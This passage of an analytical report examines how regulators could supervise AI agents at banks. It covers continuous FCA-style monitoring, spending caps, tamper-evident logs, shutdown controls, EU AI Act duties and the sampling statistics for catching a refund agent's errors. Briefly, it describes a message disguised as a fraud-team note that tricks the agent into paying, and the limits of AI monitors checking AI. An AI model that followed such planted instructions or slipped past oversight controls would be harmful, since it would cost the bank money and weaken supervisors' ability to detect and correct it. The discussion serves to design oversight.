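| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits while a person monitors | Decides and pays claims, like the refund agent | Mills advises against this level |

The refund agent is at the observer level, where Mills finds that several existing rules work less well. For example, the UK's Senior Managers Regime requires named individuals to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their part of the business. Mills thinks the regime works well up to the consultant level. But when an AI system acts alone, a manager may find it hard to show that they had meaningful control.

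Mills still considers the overall framework sound. Firm-by-firm supervision would remain the foundation, with continuous monitoring added to it. Reed and colleagues cite the review to support their argument, but their position is more radical because they want real-time oversight to replace retrospective oversight.

Under the model, firms would send the FCA structured data more or less continuously, or whenever a significant event occurred. Mills mentions market transactions and orders, complaints, prices, and measures of whether customers are getting good outcomes. The FCA's tools would compare the data across firms in near real time. Most of this information is about results, so the FCA might see that a bank's rejected claims had doubled without seeing every step its agent took.

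Supervisory agents would do different work at each stage of regulation. AI would speed up authorisation, where firms apply for permission to operate. In supervision, agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, generate information requests and track open issues. Mills is less specific about enforcement, but expects tools that detect possible market abuse sooner and wants the FCA to act more quickly on what it learns.

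People would still make decisions on intervention and enforcement, and would handle the FCA's engagement with firms except for "agent-to-agent communication", in which a supervisory agent exchanges information directly with a firm's agent. It is unclear how a person would oversee those exchanges. The agents would save little time if a supervisor had to approve every message, but without any approval the FCA would be close to the observer level that Mills advises against.

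Mills proposes that the FCA proceed in phases but gives no dates for them. The FCA would begin with tools that make its current work more efficient, prepare for agents to handle more of each supervisory process, and develop monitoring of risks across firms. It would also have to retrain staff and get its supervision, policy, intelligence and enforcement teams to work together more closely. Mills recommends a study of whether firms need to make all their data machine-readable or whether agents could start exchanging information case by case. Separately, he recommends a review, within three to six months, of general-purpose AI tools that fall outside FCA regulation.

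### What the FCA has done since

The recommendations do not bind the FCA. The review's accompanying web page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026), presents them as proposals "for the FCA Board to consider".

The FCA had already announced an internally developed AI tool to speed up authorisations as part of its 2026/27 work programme. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reported that the programme also included a test of automated data-sharing in a sandbox, a controlled setting for trials. That test seems to be the closest of these projects to the data flows Mills describes. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets.

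On 19 October the FCA went further and said it planned to become an "agentic regulator". Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that the FCA would use AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse firms' activity and intervene faster. Three days later, Rathi's draft speech for a City of London dinner was more cautious. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reported that agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgments. These statements fit Mills's consultant and approver levels, but they do not appear to be a formal board decision to adopt the model, with dates for firms to start sending continuous data.

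The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. A supervisor would find it easier to get data on those products from a company it regulates.

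### The refund agent under continuous supervision

If the OCC adopted the Mills model, the $8 billion bank would send it a daily record of each refund claim, showing the amount, the customer's language, the agent's decision, the model version, and whether anyone later reversed the decision.

Before the June update, the agent rejects 30% of claims in every language. After the update, it also rejects many valid claims in Spanish, which raises the rejection rate for all Spanish-language claims to 53%. The bank receives about 224 of these claims in the first week. At the earlier rate, the agent would reject about 67 of them, but the OCC's system counts about 119 rejections, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. The system also records that the bank has just changed models, and it drafts a request for an explanation, which an OCC supervisor approves. The bank retests the agent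 and finds the fault in June instead of the following March.

This is an advantage, and it doesn't require the OCC to read customers' messages. But the data show only that rejections have increased. A gang that had begun sending false claims in Spanish could produce the same figures, and the agent would be right to reject those claims. The supervisor needs the bank's answer before she can tell whether the agent is making more mistakes.

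Other faults would leave the figures unchanged. If the update made the agent reject valid claims and pay invalid ones in equal numbers, the rejection rate would stay at 30%. The OCC might learn of the fault only when customers complained or the bank reversed enough decisions. To find it sooner, someone would have to judge a sample of the claims again. People could review a small sample, but checking most of the claims would take a second AI.

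The OCC's system also found the fault only because somebody had chosen to record the customer's language. If the agent had mishandled claims about joint accounts, and the daily record had no column for them, the overall figures might have barely changed. An AI that read the claims themselves would be more likely to notice. So there's a strong case for giving supervisors the full logs, but doing so conflicts with the equally reasonable wish to send them as little customer data as possible.

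Continuous supervision would add the least at a bank that already compared its rejection rates by language every day, and the most at a bank that had never thought to compare them or preferred not to know the results.

### AI that checks AI

Supervisors have little international guidance on how far they can rely on one AI system to check another. Mills mentions two documents from 2026: a toolkit for supervisors from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), and guidance on sound practices for adopting AI from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across major economies. The FSB's guidance was still a consultation report when Mills cited it in July. Mills calls both documents initial resources and says the international bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

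Mills makes it a condition that the FCA's AI meet the expectations the FCA sets for firms, including explainable and auditable decisions and appropriate human oversight. This condition is hard to meet with a language model. If a model's account of why it rejected a claim is unreliable, a similar model's account of why it flagged the rejection is unreliable too.

A supervisor can avoid part of the problem by treating a flag only as a reason to examine the flagged claims. She then bases her criticism of the bank on the claims themselves, which she can read, so the monitor's reasoning matters much less. This helps with false alarms but not with faults the monitor misses. The OCC would still have to check some unflagged claims by hand to find out how much its monitor was missing, so continuous supervision would still require sampling.

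### Cost, confidentiality and blame

Making the data comparable would probably cost more than handling its volume. Rathi put the FCA's data sets at a billion rows a day, and it would take 200,000 agents as busy as the refund agent to produce that many actions. Log entries can be much longer than rows of market data, but one bank's agent would still add little. To make the data comparable, banks would have to agree on what counts as a claim, a rejection and a reversal, and then change their systems to report them in the same way.

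Mills acknowledges this burden. Larger firms might be able to start sooner, while smaller ones may need simpler interfaces, longer transitions or some other arrangement. In return, firms should receive fewer one-off requests for data. The idea has some industry support. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, John Allan of the Investment Association, which represents UK investment managers, named AI-enabled supervisory tools among the review's especially important proposals. It is unclear whether the association's members would be as keen after seeing the reporting requirements.

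Constant monitoring could also make firms too cautious. A bank that expects a question from its supervisor every time a figure moves may decide not to try a new product, even a good one. Mills therefore wants the FCA to consider how large a problem has to be before it responds.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection to sending full logs than to sending summary figures. The OCC already has a right to see any record at a national bank, but with full logs it would hold many more of them. An examiner who reads forty files leaves the rest at the bank, whereas a continuous feed would put a second copy of payment histories and customers' messages on the supervisor's systems. A thief who broke into those systems could take the records of many banks at once. The supervisor's software could instead read the logs on the bank's computers and send back only what it flagged, but the bank would then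 control what the software could read.

Continuous data would also make it harder for a supervisor to say it did not know about a problem. Suppose the figures showed the problem with Spanish-language claims in June and the OCC did nothing until September. The bank could say that the OCC had seen the same figures and raised no concern. It might also cut back its own monitoring because it assumed the OCC was watching.

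Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's position that firms using agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations. That makes clear who must comply, but it won't stop customers and politicians from asking why the supervisor did not act on the data it had. Reed and colleagues worry that firms will avoid knowledge that could later be used against them. A supervisor could be similarly tempted to ask for less data than it needs.

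Keeping people in charge of decisions partly addresses the legal risks public bodies face when they automate. The Dutch tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay with a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result. A supervisor that opened an investigation because of a faulty automated flag should expect to be held responsible in the same way.

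Human approval protects firms only if the person who approves has time to disagree. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will stop judging for themselves and accept what an AI suggests. A supervisor who gets forty draft information requests in an afternoon and spends five minutes on each may approve nearly all of them, even though each could take a bank several days to answer.

Reaching a person also takes time. If fraudsters began exploiting the $50,000 hole in the agent's limits at midnight, the supervisor's monitor might flag the first payment within a minute, but the official who could order the bank to stop would probably be asleep. A $500 limit in the payment system would block the payment even if no one was watching.

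## The case for building limits and records into agents

Examiners and automated monitors both depend on what the bank built into its systems beforehand. Suppose the refund agent uses the same login as the refund staff, and nobody records which model version decided each claim. An examiner can't separate the agent's decisions from the employees', and neither can an automated monitor that receives the same data every day. Some researchers therefore want rules that specify, before a firm deploys an agent, what it may do and what it must record.

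*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent safety to road safety. Training an AI model to behave well is like training drivers, but roads also have traffic lights and speed cameras, which help even when a driver is careless. The paper proposes similar safeguards outside the agent.

### What to build in

An examiner first needs to know which agent did what. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's important outputs, such as payment requests. The identifier could point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. In the paper's example, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, matches the identifier on a transaction to the card, and asks the company operating the agent to investigate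 or shut it down. At the refund bank, an examiner could use identifiers to pull all claims decided since the June update and compare them with earlier ones.

Permissions and spending caps limit the damage an agent can do. They have to apply to amounts and recipients because, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, a rule that lets an agent reach the payment system does not specify which payments it may make. The paper also warns against the most common approach, which is to put the checks inside the agent's own software. This approach is the weakest because one fault can disable both the agent and its checks, and the same team can change both under the same deadline. These risks are another reason to move the refund agent's $500 limit into the payment system.

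A cap on each refund isn't enough. If a gang filed 10,000 false claims for $499 each overnight and the agent accepted them, the bank would lose nearly $5 million without any refund exceeding the cap. The agent normally pays out about $134,000 a day, so the bank could also cap the daily total at $200,000. On an unusually busy day, the daily cap might delay some honest customers' refunds.

A person can approve each hard-to-undo action before the agent takes it. This requires software that Chan and colleagues (2025) call an "oversight layer", which detects when an action needs a person's attention and lets that person reject it or supply missing information. For refunds, rejections may need approval most, because the customer may give up. The agent rejects about 240 claims a day. Checking them at three minutes each would take 12 hours a day, or about one and a half full-time employees, compared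 with five to check every claim. After the June update, those employees would see about eight wrongly rejected Spanish-language claims a day. They might still approve those rejections, since people tend to ignore frequent warnings, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

The agent also needs an action log. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that a firm can design an agent to record its own activity automatically and in detail, which is an advantage over human staff. The 2024 visibility paper suggests that the company running the agent and the company whose tool it uses can each keep a log. An examiner could then compare the refunds in the agent's log with those in the payment system's log.

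*Five Primitives* criticises ordinary logs because the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays them. A tamper-evident log reduces this problem. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Altering or deleting an entry later breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. The bank could rebuild the whole chain, so it also needs to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. An examiner can then confirm that nobody has rewritten the log since, but not that the entries were true when the software made them.

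Detailed logs contain a lot of information about customers. Chan and colleagues suggest giving investigators only the detail they need, for instance by withholding names until investigators show a compelling reason to identify someone.

Finally, the bank needs to be able to suspend the agent no matter what the agent is doing. It could cancel the credentials that the payment system requires before accepting an instruction. Chan and colleagues (2025) also propose separate "agent channels", which would let a service shut out agents while people continue to use it. An examiner can watch the bank suspend the agent in a test. However, stopping one agent may not stop others it has started, and the 2024 paper found no reliable way to tell when an agent has created another.

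### How much of this exists

Firms can already buy some of these measures. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID and WSO2 Agent Manager among the services that manage agents' identities and access. Free frameworks for coordinating agents are also available, but they contain legal controls only if firms set them up that way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

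Many firms do not seem to use what is available. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agents' activity from people's.

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days. But they ran on accounts with far more access than any of their tasks required, because the access system had no process for fitting an account to an agent. The logs recorded the agents' tool use, but nobody could trace the entries to particular decisions. The agents also relied on an outdated policy, so they put some customers through checks that were no longer necessary.

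This is only one deployment, and the people who built it wrote the account. The case supports examination as well as built-in records, since internal audit found the outdated policy and the untraceable logs. But auditors who discover that a log lacks case numbers can't easily add them afterwards. Guda and colleagues conclude that a firm should be able to reconstruct a decision from a single case number, which means attaching that number to every step as the agent takes it.

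Records are harder to connect when several agents share a task. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), existing audit rules assume one application and one transaction. If the refund agent hands a document check to a supplier's agent, the examiner may have to combine logs from two companies whose clocks are not synchronised. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) would require a single record of who passed authority to whom, and a way to find every result that relied on an unauthorised step. The paper sets out these requirements but does not present a working system.

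An agent that belongs to a stranger, such as a customer's agent that files hundreds of false claims, may have no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes exposing such an agent to distinctive text, called a canary, which the agent's vendor can search for in its own records to find the owner. Detection was nearly perfect when nobody tried to evade it. An owner could filter out more elaborate canaries only by making the agent worse at its task.

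### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making these measures a general legal duty, but only for uses it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. An EU bank's agent that scores loan applicants could therefore be covered, but a refund agent probably would not be. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many will not be high-risk.

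Article 12 requires that the agent be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of the logs, which are to identify risks and substantial modifications and to support monitoring by both the supplier and the company using the system.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Guda and colleagues add that more autonomous systems need stronger oversight.

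The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a bank that uses an agent to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and to monitor the agent according to the supplier's instructions. If the bank has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. An organization chart gives an examiner poor evidence of compliance, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends looking for a named reviewer, the events that trigger intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

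The bank must also keep the logs for at least six months, which would be too short for an annual examination. If the agent started making errors in June and the examiner came in March, the logs from the first three months could be gone. Banks may keep the logs longer, because Article 26 makes them part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The article also treats a bank as having met the monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in that law. So for banks, the Act adds duties on records and human oversight but leaves much of the monitoring to the controls that examiners already assess.

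None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A private firm's system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore install a lending agent in November 2027 and stay outside these duties until it significantly changed the agent's design. Regulators and banks may well disagree about whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

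Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents poorly even where it applies. Article 14 assumes that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. The Act requires suppliers to design the means of oversight, but it doesn't clearly require the companies using the system to implement complex measures. A kill switch requires someone to specify in advance what should trigger it, and undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to.

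The criticism of kill switches is only partly right. An automatic trigger has to be specified in advance, but a person with a stop button can use it for a reason nobody foresaw. The difficulty is that the person has to notice the problem soon enough, so a limit that works without anyone noticing is attractive. Stock trading has had one for years.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stock trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. On the eighth, orders meant for the new code activated an old function, which kept sending orders to exchanges because it couldn't detect that the customers'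 orders had already been filled. The system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute while people tried to work out what was wrong.

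The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject orders that exceed set limits on price or size, that appear to be duplicates, or that would take a customer or the broker past a set limit on credit or capital. The broker must control these limits itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

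Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions reached several billion dollars, so a working limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

A broker's limit is much easier to examine than its trading software. The examiner can ask the firm to send an oversized order in a test environment, confirm that the system rejects it, and check that every route to the exchange passes through the same control. She doesn't need to understand the trading strategy, and the result stays valid when the strategy changes. A yearly review can therefore be enough, provided the firm repeats the test whenever it changes the limit or adds a route. The review must also consider how the software might fail. The SEC criticised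 Knight's own assessment for mostly listing existing controls rather than considering how the system that sent its orders might malfunction.

Researchers have begun to apply the rule to AI. Guda and colleagues describe work by Rashie and Rashi that turns the requirements of this and other financial rules into conditions that a computer can formally prove an agent meets. That work doesn't analyse how an attacker might get around those conditions.

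### Where the comparison with trading fails

Knight's orders did their damage through their number and size, which software can count. But the payment system can't distinguish a wrongly rejected $240 claim from a rightly rejected one. The caps would never take effect, because an agent that rejects too many claims pays out less money.

The bank could build in some limits on the content of decisions. For example, its software could block the agent from recording a rejection unless it had asked for any missing document and waited ten days, or had named one of the grounds the law allows. This would stop an agent that skipped a required step. But the software can check only that the agent named a ground, so someone still has to judge whether that ground fits the customer's case.

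The bank could also suspend the agent automatically if it rejected more than 40% of the claims in any language in a week. That limit would have caught the June fault, which raised the rejection rate for Spanish-language claims to 53%, but not a fault in a group of claims that nobody had thought to count separately. Trading firms have less of this problem because almost any runaway program eventually produces too many orders or too large a position.

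### Limits and usefulness

Firms use agents to avoid the cost of having people make each decision, so every human approval reduces the benefit. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent.

Gong (2026) gives the best reply in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, arguing that "bounded autonomy" is meant to increase the number of actions a firm can safely delegate. A bank that could not cap its agent's payments might not let it make any. Gong's argument is conceptual, without measurements, but it is plausible for caps, which add almost no burden when most claims are small. It is weaker for approvals, since the refund bank would need those 12 hours of staff time every day.

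The market may also provide less oversight than society needs. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI companies could hesitate to let users restrict activities the companies profit from, such as financial transactions. This is an argument for making some limits compulsory.

### Harm within the limits

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives an example much like the refund agent, in which an agent has valid authority to issue refunds up to a set amount. That authority allows it to pay $240 but doesn't determine whether it should pay this customer in these circumstances.

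This is correct, and tighter permissions can't solve it as long as the bank wants the agent to use judgment. Supporters can reply that caps limit financial losses and that good records make the remaining errors possible to find, but someone still has to look for those errors. Built-in limits would let examiners and monitors spend less time on runaway payments and more on whether the agent's decisions are right.

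### Waiting for standards

The technical standards meant to tell suppliers in detail how to comply with the AI Act are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The Digital Omnibus cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It lists "Agentic AI" under other emerging technologies in its codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. By the time a detailed standard for agents exists, firms may be using different products.

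Supervisors can require a spending cap or a shutdown test without waiting for a standard. The market access rule requires brokers to set appropriate limits, apply them automatically and review them, without specifying what the limits should be. A bank supervisor could take the same approach to the refund agent and let the bank choose the technology.

Identifiers depend much more on common standards because they are useful only if other parties can recognise them (Chan et al., 2025). The refund bank can label its own agent today, but that label won't help it identify a customer's agent that uses a different labelling system or none.

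## What can sampling and periodic review detect?

A spending cap can't show whether the refund agent rejects the right claims, so someone has to read its decisions. Examiners read very few of them, often months after the agent made them. If errors are common, this is less of a handicap than the total of 1.8 million actions a year suggests.

### How examiners choose what to read

The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for examiners, describes two methods. In a judgmental sample, the examiner picks items where she expects trouble, based on signs such as customer complaints, recent changes and fast growth. In a statistical sample, she uses a random number generator to pick them. Only a statistical sample lets her draw conclusions about the items she did not read.

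In one of the booklet's examples, examiners check whether a bank is still counting interest on 100 troubled loans when it shouldn't be. They read 24, including the four riskiest, and find five errors, four of them in those four loans. They can report five errors in 24 loans, but they can't conclude that about a fifth of the 100 loans are wrong, because they deliberately read the worst-looking ones.

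Another example resembles the refunds department. A bank's internal auditors tested some of the past year's claims under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers disputed debit-card payments among other things, and found two violations. The examiners consider the audit programme satisfactory, so they sample only from the claims the auditors did not test, and their conclusion applies only to those claims.

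Supervisors also use risk to decide which banks and departments to examine. In 2020 the OCC supervised more than 1,000 banks that lent to consumers. It examined 63 of them for discrimination in lending, according to *Fair Lending* (2022), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The OCC chose the 63 using risk assessments and statistical analysis of lending data. A bank or department that looks safe may therefore have no files sampled that year, however good the sampling method is.

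### What a random sample can detect

Let p be the agent's failure rate, the share of its actions that break a rule or cause harm. A randomly chosen action is fine with probability 1 − p. If the examiner chooses n actions, they are all fine with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that she sees at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, she needs (1 − p)^n to equal 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so she needs roughly 3/p items. The OCC uses the same formula for its table of sample sizes, which lists 59 items to test for a 5% failure rate and 299 for 1%.

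The formula does not include the total number of actions. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US listed companies, likewise says population size has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. The table applies the formula to the refund agent's 1.825 million actions a year.

| Failure rate | Failures a year | Random items needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 60 random items include one |
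|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91,250 | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 18,250 | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1,825 | about 3,000 | 6% |
| 0.01% | about 180 | about 30,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 18 | 280,000–300,000 | 0.06% |

The last row has a range because the 3/p rule gives 300,000, but a sample that large is a substantial part of the year's actions, and correcting for this lowers the number to about 280,000. No examination team could read that many actions. Even if one did, it would find on average only about three of the 18 harmful ones. Reading whole claims, at six actions each, reduces the sample to about 45,000 claims, which is still 15% of the year's total.

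Sampling can handle a large volume of actions, but it tends to miss rare failures. An examiner who wants to know whether an agent's failure rate is above 5% needs no bigger a sample if the agent takes 50,000 actions a day than if it takes 5,000. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a system that fails often, but it is nearly useless for finding particular bad actions.

A supervisor may, however, care more about the number of people harmed than about the failure rate. If the busier agent also took 18 harmful actions a year, its failure rate would be a tenth as high and the examiner would need to sample ten times as many items. The OCC booklet's lowest "tolerance rate", the failure rate that examiners want to rule out, is 1%. That rate means one bad decision every couple of weeks for a clerk who decides ten claims a day, but 50 bad actions a day for the refund agent. Examiners who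 want a lower rate have to consult the OCC's economists, and the booklet warns that no sample can establish a rate of zero.

A clean sample is also easy to misread. If the examiner finds no failures in 59 actions, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 5%, which still allows up to 250 faulty actions a day. If she finds three, the upper limit in the OCC table is 12.62%. But the booklet's method doesn't cover the claim that the rate is definitely above 5%, which she might want to make to a reluctant bank.

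The sample size also depends on how confident the examiner wants to be. The OCC expects at least 90%. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), compared seven large audit firms. The firms generally required 90–95% confidence for the most significant risks in a company's accounts but only 33–50% for low risks, based on all the evidence, including samples. At 50% confidence, 14 items are enough to test for a 5% failure rate. If the refund bank's auditors followed a similar practice, the "low risk" label would reduce their testing of the agent as well as the examiner's interest in it. The FRC also found audits where staff tested too few items because they overestimated what their other evidence proved, usually with no written explanation.

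### Choosing where to look

An examiner who has some idea of what harmful actions look like can do much better than a random sample. Suppose a filter marks 1% of the agent's actions as suspicious, such as refunds just under the $500 limit or rejections that the customer later disputed, and that these include 80% of the harmful ones. Then about 15 of the year's 18 harmful actions are among 18,250 marked ones, a rate of 1 in 1,250. Reading about 3,700 marked actions, nearly all of them harmless, gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action. Without the filter, she would have to read 280,000 actions for the same chance.

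The other 20% of the harmful actions, about four, are among the 1.8 million actions that the filter did not mark. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, she would need to read about a million of the unmarked actions. It is also hard to verify that the filter catches 80%. The bank can test it against known failures, but the filter's designers may have had those kinds of failures in mind. The filter could miss a new kind entirely.

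Fair-lending examiners have long used a filter like this. When they compare loan files by hand, the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023) handbook tells them to set aside applicants who were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified. Supervisors have found that discrimination is more likely among the applicants in between. Signs of a borderline case include an unusually fast denial and an applicant who narrowly missed the standard. The equivalent for the refund agent would be claims with mixed evidence.

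Dividing the claims into groups and sampling each group separately can help even more. In the earlier example, the agent gets 25% of Spanish-language claims wrong and 2% of the rest. A random sample of 59 claims would include only two or three in Spanish. The examiner would have a 45% chance of seeing at least one wrong decision among them, and about a 12% chance of seeing at least two, the minimum she would need to suspect a pattern. If she took 59 Spanish-language claims and 59 others, she would expect about 15 errors in the first group and one in the second.

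The OCC booklet would guide her toward this approach. It allows examiners to draw from each group in proportion to its size. If that gives a group fewer than five items, they should reconsider whether they have defined the population properly. The PCAOB standard also suggests grouping similar items, and tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling. For the refund agent, that might mean examining every refund close to the $500 limit.

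Sampling can also show whether the bank is well managed, if the examiner samples the bank's own checks. Suppose the bank's staff re-decided 3,000 randomly chosen claims last year. If she re-reads 59 of those, a reviewer who approved everything unread could easily pass, because most of the agent's decisions are right. A better test would be to have the bank slip 59 deliberately wrong decisions into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers catch all of them, she can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of errors of the kinds planted, though the result doesn't cover other kinds. She needs the same 59 items whether the agent takes 5,000 actions a day or 5 million, which supports the case for examining controls.

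### Failures that come in clusters

An agent's failures often share a cause, such as a new model version or a particular kind of message. Suppose a faulty version ran for one month and got 12% of its actions wrong, and the agent made no errors in the other eleven months. The failure rate for the year is 1%. An examiner who reads 299 actions drawn at random from the whole year has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure and will find about three on average.

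But suppose she asks for 299 actions from a single month, because those are easier for the bank to supply. If she picks the month at random, she has an 11 in 12 chance of finding no failures and a 1 in 12 chance of finding about 36. The average is still three, but she will probably conclude that the agent is either very reliable or very unreliable. This is a good reason to follow the PCAOB standard, under which auditors testing controls should ideally select items from the entire period.

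An examiner who finds a cluster of exceptions can use it to decide where to look next. In another of the OCC booklet's examples, examiners test 31 loans from a bank's three lending channels and find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. Five loans are too few to estimate that channel's error rate, but the examiners may ask the bank what happened and then draw a new sample from that channel alone. An examiner can do the same with the refund agent only if its records show which version, language and tools each claim involved.

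A rare trigger is harder to find by reading sampled records. Suppose a message worded like a note from the bank's fraud team can get the agent to pay, and 18 customers a year send one by chance. A random sample will almost certainly miss all 18. But an examiner who suspects this can send such a message from a test account, and one attempt may be enough to confirm it. The bank can then search a year of messages for similar wording and find most of the other cases.

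The same trigger makes last year's failure rate a poor guide to next year's. The formula measures only how often the agent failed with the customers it had. If someone posts the wording online, dishonest customers could learn it, and 18 cases a year could become hundreds a day without any change to the agent.

### How long a fault can last

Even if a sample is certain to catch a fault, it can't do so until the next examination. On the 18-month cycle for small banks, a fault that starts at a random time will run for nine months on average before then. If it spoils 1% of the refund agent's actions, or 50 a day, it would spoil an average of about 13,700 actions before the examiner arrived, and twice as many if it started just after her last visit. On the $8 billion bank's annual cycle, the average would be about 9,100.

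Some reviews are much further apart. The FDIC, which examines many state-chartered banks, schedules some consumer compliance examinations 54 to 66 months apart and others 66 to 78 months apart, with a risk analysis at the mid-point. According to the law firm Buchalter (2025), the longest cycle for banks with more than $3 billion in assets is 24 to 36 months. With 36 months between examinations, the same fault would last a year and a half on average and affect about 27,400 actions.

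These figures are optimistic, because the examination may miss the fault. An examiner who reads 59 recent actions has only a 45% chance of seeing a 1% fault. If she misses it, the fault continues for another 18 months until the next examination, when she has the same 45% chance. The average delay is then about 31 months. Reading 299 actions instead reduces it to about ten months. Only more frequent examinations can reduce it below nine months.

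Spreading the reading out works much better. Reading one random action a day adds up to about 550 over 18 months. If a fault affects 1% of actions, daily reading would find the first failure after 100 days on average, by which time the fault would have affected about 5,000 actions. An examiner who read all 550 at the end of the cycle would almost certainly find the fault, but on average nine months after it began. The bank's own staff are better placed to read actions daily than an examiner who visits once a year.

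This comparison assumes that a reviewer who sees the failure will recognize it as new. An agent that normally gets 2% of claims wrong will produce errors whether or not anything has changed, so a reviewer can't conclude much from one more. The bank would need to check about 1,400 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. At one claim a day, that would take almost four years, so small changes in quality are hard to find quickly even with daily reading.

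A short-lived fault may be gone before the examiner arrives. If a fault lasts three months and examinations are 18 months apart, there is only a one in six chance that it is still present when she examines the agent. She can still find it if she samples from the whole period since the last examination, which matters to the customers whose claims the agent rejected. But such a sample is weaker evidence about the agent as it is now. Under the OCC booklet, sample results apply only to the period sampled. One of its examples covers only the last six months of mortgages, because the bank changed its controls six months ago.

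An examiner should probably sample each version of an agent's model separately. The refund bank changed versions in June, so in March the examiner would need 59 actions from each version to test both for a 5% failure rate. If the bank changes versions again in April, her report may reach the board after the bank has replaced the agent she tested, but a finding that the bank does not retest new versions would still be useful.

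### Testing every record

Examiners don't need to sample for some errors, because a simple database search can check every record. They could ask for every refund above $500, every claim the agent paid twice and every answer sent after the legal deadline. A database can easily search 1.8 million actions, and the search would find all 18 harmful actions in a year if they were all of these kinds. Of the methods discussed here, only this one can find individual bad actions at the agent's scale.

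It works because a computer can recognise a late answer or a double payment, but deciding whether a rejection was fair takes judgment. The most developed method for testing such decisions across a whole population comes from fair lending.

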